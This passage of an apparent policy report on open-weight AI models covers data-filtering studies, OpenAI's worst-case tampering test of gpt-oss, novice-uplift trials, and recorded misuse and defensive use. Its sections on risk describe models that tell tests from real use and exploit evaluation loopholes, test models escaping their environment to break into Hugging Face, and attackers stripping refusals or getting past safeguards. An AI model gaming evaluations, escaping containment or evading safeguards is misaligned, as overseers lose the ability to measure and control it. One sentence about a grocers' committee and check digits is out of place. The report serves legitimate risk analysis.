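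O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing power is a weak obstacle, but they hope that finding the right text will be a stronger one. The biology test belongs to a larger set of tests and documents that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble. This argument is reasonable for a lone amateur, but weaker if a capable group has already published an altered model.

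### Repeating the experiment

Three studies from 2026 tested filtering on other models and subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within them, which preserves more of the useful text.

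Removing tokens worked much better than removing documents. When the researchers removed tokens, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods left models scoring near chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much further training as undoing RMU when the researchers had removed tokens, and 1.5 times as much when they had removed documents.

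They also answered the common objection that a model must know about a danger to refuse to discuss it. After the same refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused other questions no more often. The model trained with whole documents removed did badly on this test, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

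Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with and without proteins from viruses. These models learn from sequences of amino acids as a language model learns from text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering out viral proteins made predictions about them clearly worse and left other predictions unchanged. For some families of viruses, however, the predictions were almost as good as without filtering.

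Further training restored the lost performance for $47 to $79. The data was easy to get because the proteins the filter removed came from a public database. This weakens the hope that such data will be hard to find, at least for specialised biology models, whose developers have relied on filtering as their main safeguard.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which make a model better at predicting its training text, they took one step in the opposite direction on these documents. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to match an unfiltered one. A model with about a billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after the combined method, about 20 times as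 many. The advantage was only threefold in their smallest model, so it may grow further in larger ones. The side effects were small, although the model also got somewhat worse at biology.

The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion on which the model was originally trained.

| Study | Models | What the researchers left out | Further training needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
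| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | Weapons-related biology | Up to 305 million tokens, or about $50 |
| Rathi and Radford | Language, up to 1.8 billion | Medical text | 1.5 to 13 times as much as after unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, up to 3 billion | Viral proteins | $47 to $79 for the largest model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Language, up to 1 billion | Medical documents | 0.10 million tokens, or 2.09 million with suppression |

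The two figures for filtering, 305 million and 0.10 million tokens, differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably in part because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, and a model can improve at that just by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual questions, which a model needs the facts to answer.

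Refusals and unlearning therefore do not survive in derivative models. Filtering, however, appears to survive ordinary fine-tuning, which accounts for most derivatives, and it delays an attacker who lacks the relevant data.

### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no model withstood the combination of further training and supplied text. The researchers note that someone who can find the text could also read it without a model's help.

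Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Filtering abusive text out of the training data does not reliably make a model harder to turn abusive. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being abusive takes no precise knowledge, whereas a fact about a virus may come from only a few documents.

The researchers also tried to improve on filtering by teaching models false biology, but this failed. They had an AI model rewrite scientific papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. The trained models often did better on the dangerous questions afterwards. The false papers may have made them familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

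OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on the full amount. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* counts this as ineffective filtering. The result is hard to interpret, though, because OpenAI only halved the data, and a model may learn most of a subject from half of the documents about it.

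Nobody knows yet whether filtering could work for hacking. The knowledge that helps attackers exploit flaws also helps programmers find and fix them, so a filter strict enough to hinder attackers might ruin the model for defenders. Filtering would also miss abilities that come from later training, as GLM-5.3's hacking skills did.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would get past the model's refusals and tested how dangerous it would then be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They eliminated almost all of the model's refusals of harmful requests while preserving its general abilities, then trained it to be as capable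 as they could in biology and hacking.

They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. The altered model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

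The hacking results were more reassuring. The extra training hardly helped, and gpt-oss never did better than o3. In simulated computer networks, all the models failed every task without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

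The study is clearly biased because OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. But there is also a bias in the opposite direction, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training. They therefore probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss added beyond them.

The comparison is a poor guide to the open models of late 2026, because both sides of it have changed. Most of the model's hacking failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Developers have worked hard on these weaknesses since then, and by August 2026 GLM-5.3 could turn flaws into working attacks on more than half of one benchmark. The scores aren't comparable because the tests differ, but an attacker now starts with a much better model. A score below o3 was reassuring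 only because o3 was below the danger level.

The marginal risk of gpt-oss has probably shrunk, since attackers have better models to choose from. But it doesn't follow that the next release will be safe. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small advances could bring open models to a dangerous level, and they thought that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. Their method remains more useful than their result, and other developers could repeat it for each new model.

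### How much help does a novice get?

Test scores measure only what a model can do. Two large biology trials, both mainly with closed models, have measured what people can do with a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety filters were off, so in that respect the models were more like open ones.

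Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the central series of tasks. With so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The detailed records suggest some benefit. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it, and people with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, though it may have had no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

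The effect was far larger when people worked only at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question. The models alone often outperformed the novices who used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Almost 90% said they had little trouble obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

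The results of the two trials are consistent if AI is better at supplying knowledge than at teaching hands-on skills. In the laboratory, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task. Both trials used models from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of this kind.

The results probably apply to open models too, at least for written work. Zhang and colleagues used the four SecureBio tests on which the altered gpt-oss had matched o3, and o3 was one of the models their novices used. An open model from August 2025 could therefore have given a novice much the same written help. It is less clear how much a closed model's safeguards would have prevented, since few participants found them an obstacle.

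### Limits of the laboratory evidence

O'Brien and colleagues point out that their tests give only a lower bound on the damage that tampering could do, because someone else may find a better method. Since a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, the evidence that refusals don't last is stronger than the evidence that filtering does.

Another problem is that the filtering experiments stopped at 6.9 billion parameters, while the leading open models have hundreds of billions. Filtering seems to remove more of the unwanted ability from larger models, as studies by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues both found. But their results differ on how durable the effect is as models grow. The further training needed to undo filtering, as a share of the original training, fell with size in the language models and rose with size in the protein models.

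Most of the tests also use substitutes, such as medical knowledge in place of weapons knowledge, or multiple-choice questions in place of tests of practical skill. This is sensible, since nobody should train a model to make a real weapon to test a filter. But a filter for medicine removes a very large and well-defined subject, whereas dangerous knowledge may be scattered more thinly among harmless documents.

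Pre-release tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability. Fine-tuning a model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did, may reveal some hidden abilities, but nobody can be sure that it reveals them all.

### Correcting a mistake after release

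In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

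The grocers' standing committee could deal with misread meat prices by adding a check digit to the rule for every shop. But Tse and colleagues note that a corrected model helps only if the people who built on the old one choose to adopt it.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most durable safeguard, but also the hardest to correct. A developer can retrain a model's refusals quickly, but if a filter misses something dangerous, the reliable remedy is to filter the data again and train a new model from scratch.

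## Recorded misuse and defensive use of open-weight models

Nobody can recall an open model after its release, so defenders need time to prepare before one with a dangerous ability comes out. They usually get some, because closed models have tended to reach each new level of ability first. In 2026, estimates of how far open models lagged behind closed ones ranged from about two to ten months.

### How soon a closed ability becomes downloadable

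On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Sebastian Raschka calculated this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) from the scores of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models on a range of general tasks. He put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

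*How far behind is open-source AI?*, an earlier calculation from the same company's scores, counts the months between each open model that outscored all previous open models and the first closed model with the same score. By this method, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed by 3.4 months in June 2026, down from a peak of almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.

The delay in hacking ability looks longer. The research group Epoch AI combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests involve writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any open model in October 2026, but closed models had reached that level six to seven months earlier.

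*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests on 70 short tasks, each of which a model could attempt five times, and on simulated company networks that a model had to break into step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such networks and a model may stall on one through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

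CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was further behind closed models in general ability than in cybersecurity. Overall, it performed about as well as a closed model from December 2025, while in cybersecurity it matched one from February 2026.

| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 months |
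| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Raschka's estimate of three months and Barry's of six to seven can both be right. They measured different abilities in different models, and Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when Barry made his estimate. Raschka also counted only closed models that the public can use, which shortens the measured delay whenever a restricted model had the ability first.

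The same gap in scores can mean a different delay in each field, because the delay also depends on how fast the closed models improve. An open model that trails by six points is three months behind if the best closed score rises by two points a month, and six months behind if it rises by one.

The choice of tests seems to matter about as much as the field, since the two general estimates for GLM-5.2 differ by more than two months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on material close to a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores probably understate the gap. AISI's figures may slightly overstate it, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

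### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 but withheld it from general release, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). It let selected organisations use the model to secure their software through Project Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. They judge that GLM-5.3 has similar abilities. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so by their account the selected organisations had a head start of less than five months.

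One set of test results supports them. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 56, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.3 was further behind in other tests, completing only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks simulated by the security firm Irregular, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the leading models did better. Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By August, GLM-5.3 had probably caught up on some tests of writing exploits, but not on hacking as a whole.

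Adding Barry's delay of six to seven months to April 7 gives a rough projection of October 7 to November 7, 2026, for an open model to match Mythos Preview more fully. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. Open models may take longer than usual to match Mythos Preview, however, because Epoch AI had judged it to be about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict when open models will repeat such a jump.

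Open models were improving quickly. In June, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average in a 32-step attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in July, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the same attack and completed it in one of ten attempts. The best closed models completed it six or seven times. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so a real company would be harder to break into.

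Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. The browser's developers publish each security fix in its public code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

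The whole Firefox project, however, cost more than $100,000, including the work of building a realistic test environment. The team spent about as much on Google Chrome without producing a working attack. Still, the Firefox result suggests that repairing the flaws an open model finds may not be enough, because a published repair can help attackers until users install it.

### Crime and espionage

The best-documented AI-assisted attacks used a closed model. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November, it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the tool against about thirty targets, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards, but Anthropic noticed them and banned their accounts.

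LameHug, a malicious program that Ukraine's computer emergency team found in July 2025, used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. The program sent requests to the model and ran the Windows commands it got back, which gathered details about the computer and copied documents. Hackers had emailed LameHug to government officials, and the team linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian military group APT28.

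The model added little, because a competent hacker could have written those commands in advance, although antivirus software may find varying commands harder to recognise. The hackers used the model through Hugging Face's online service rather than running it themselves, so a closed model would probably have worked as well. In November 2025, Google described an experimental malicious program that prompted Gemini, Google's own closed model, to rewrite the program's code to avoid detection.

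Criminals seem to use whichever kind of model is convenient. The security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals in 2025 under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other on xAI's closed Grok.

Some reports of crimes committed with open-weight models turn out to be wrong. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The ransomware was a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had never used it on a victim.

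The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, says that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by October 6, 2026, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, is more worried. He argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could manage teams of hacking agents much as the attackers in Anthropic's reports did, but on private machines where no provider would see them. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Cyber apocalypse now*, he explains why AI has so far favoured defenders. The two views are compatible if one describes the past and the other describes a capability that attackers have only just obtained.

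### Sexual images of real people and children

The case that open weights have added to harm is much stronger for sexual images. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of open image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, each made to produce images of a particular person. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times. About 96% depicted women, and many were meant to produce sexual images. Making a variant took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on an ordinary home computer.

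AI-generated child abuse imagery is also growing quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. It has reported that offenders fine-tune freely available video models on real abuse material. The total doesn't separate videos made with open models from those made with closed ones, but such fine-tuning would be hard to do through a company's service without getting caught.

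Closed models can also do great harm. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to undress women and girls in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Grok was built into X, so anyone could make and publish an image in the same place.

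After a public outcry and several government investigations, xAI restricted the feature. It acted slowly and its first restrictions were incomplete, but it could change the service for every user. The makers of Stable Diffusion and Flux can't change the 35,000 variants. A closed model sometimes worked just as well for making these images, but open models also let users work privately, depict people they chose and keep a working copy of the model.

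### Fraud and influence operations

The *International AI Safety Report* describes AI-assisted scams as well documented but says there is limited systematic data on how common or serious they are. In February 2025, criminals imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and phoned wealthy business people, asking for money they said would free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which the police later froze. Nobody has said publicly which program produced the voice. Both open models and commercial services can copy a voice from a short recording, so the case isn't evidence for or against open weights.

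Fraudsters have used closed models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users offered Claude for writing messages in romance scams.

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, is one of the few influence operations confirmed to have used an open-weight model. The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that the network was running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. It had previously used OpenAI's closed models, which were good enough for writing the articles. Llama 3 was more than a year old and no longer close to the frontier. The main benefit of switching was probably independence from a company that could close the operators' accounts, as OpenAI has done to several other influence operations.

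### Finding flaws and responding to attacks

Defenders have used AI to find far more flaws than attackers are publicly known to have exploited. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). It rated 1,097 of them medium or high in severity, and some were about 40 years old.

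These are counts of discoveries, and repairs take longer. Ament and colleagues cite one completed repair. GLM-5.3's attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied partly on an unpublished flaw, so the team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in its October 27 release.

For organisations with access to Mythos Preview, a closed model worked at least as well. The open model's advantage was that those without such access could use it. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not just to the customers of a few companies. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with GLM-5.3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

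Open models can also be much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated an average cost of $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. At those prices, both volunteers who maintain free software and criminals looking for flaws could afford many more scans.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Someone investigating a breach has to show the model the attacker's code and commands, which an AI company's filters can mistake for an attack. Records of the breach may also contain passwords that the investigator doesn't want to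 send to an outside provider. *When guardrails go wrong* calls the incident a clear example of why open models make cyber defence easier.

The Hugging Face case is a good example of one benefit of open weights, but the lack of refusals that helped its investigators also helps attackers. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. A closed model that accepted such requests from Hugging Face's investigators but refused them from strangers could have offered much of the same help, though Hugging Face would have needed that access before the attack began.

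### Private machines and safety research

Running a model privately also helps people who aren't under attack. In 2025, the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and Meta installed a version of Llama on the International Space Station, where it could answer questions from technical documents without the connection to Earth that an ordinary hosted model would need. Most private use leaves no public record, so defenders' successes with open models are probably undercounted too.

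Safety research offers clearer evidence, because researchers publish which models they used. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's closed GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so a closed model was enough to discover the problem.

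In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in an open Qwen model to study what had changed inside it. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and they found a pattern in those numbers that separated the hostile answers from the ordinary ones. When they removed this pattern as the model ran, most of the hostile behaviour disappeared. They needed the model's weights for this, and only OpenAI's staff could study GPT-4o's internal activity.

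The tampering experiments on open models also needed weights, and AISI says some of its work on model transparency needs them too. Much of this research doesn't require the most dangerous models. Soligo and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter model, so a developer could support such work by publishing a smaller model even if it kept its largest one closed.

### Why incident counts mislead

A company that hosts a closed model can link suspicious requests from one account and publish a report on the abuse. An open-weight developer usually has nothing to report, because it can't see how people use the model on their own machines.

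Suppose criminals misuse a closed model 100 times and an open one 500 times. The closed model's provider detects 40% of its cases, while outside investigators identify the open model in 2% of its cases. The public record then shows 40 cases with the closed model and 10 with the open one, although misuse of the open model was five times as common. These percentages are invented because nobody knows the real ones, and the same record could also arise if the closed model were misused more often.

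The known open-model cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Investigators could identify LameHug's model because its name appeared in the program's code, and Hawkins and colleagues could count image variants because people had listed them on public websites. A careful spy who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server leaves much less evidence. Victims often learn how an attacker got in but not whether the attacker used a model.

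Commercial interests affect the record too. Anthropic's misuse reports show customers and governments that it monitors its own models, and its analysis of GLM-5.3 concerns a competitor's product. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against the protected Claude models. The GLM-5.3 finding fits the experience of Ament and colleagues, who met no refusals when they used the model to attack Firefox.

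The lack of a known attack with GLM-5.3 by early October is therefore weak evidence that nobody had used it for one. Espionage often goes unnoticed for months. The lack of known attacks is somewhat better evidence against a sudden wave of destructive attacks, because hospitals and companies notice when their computers stop working, whatever model the attacker used. Researchers could count such attacks before and after a major release without identifying the model used, though attackers' other tools and defenders' habits would be changing at the same time.

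### Did developers change after an incident?

The fourth test of convergence is whether developers revise a practice when it fails. No known misuse of an open-weight model in 2025 or 2026 seems to have led several developers to make the same change. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 because of what the model could do in tests, before anyone outside the company had misused it. Anthropic likewise restricted Mythos Preview because of its abilities. Acting before an incident is better than acting after, but each company decided on its own, and they chose different restrictions.

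An earlier case comes closest to passing the test. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found that LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of images, linked to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used LAION's data to train Stable Diffusion. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in August 2024. In April 2024, ten companies, including Stability AI, Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI, promised to guard their training data against such material. The discovery probably contributed to the promise, though child-safety groups had also been pressing the companies.

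Published practices reflect the promise less than one might expect. Most of the image and video generators that Casper and colleagues surveyed were released without any mention of filtered training data, though several of these came from companies that had not signed the promise.

Pressure from payment companies had a more visible effect on Civitai, the main website for sharing variants of image models. In May 2025 the site banned models made to imitate real people. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where the news outlet 404 Media found them that July.
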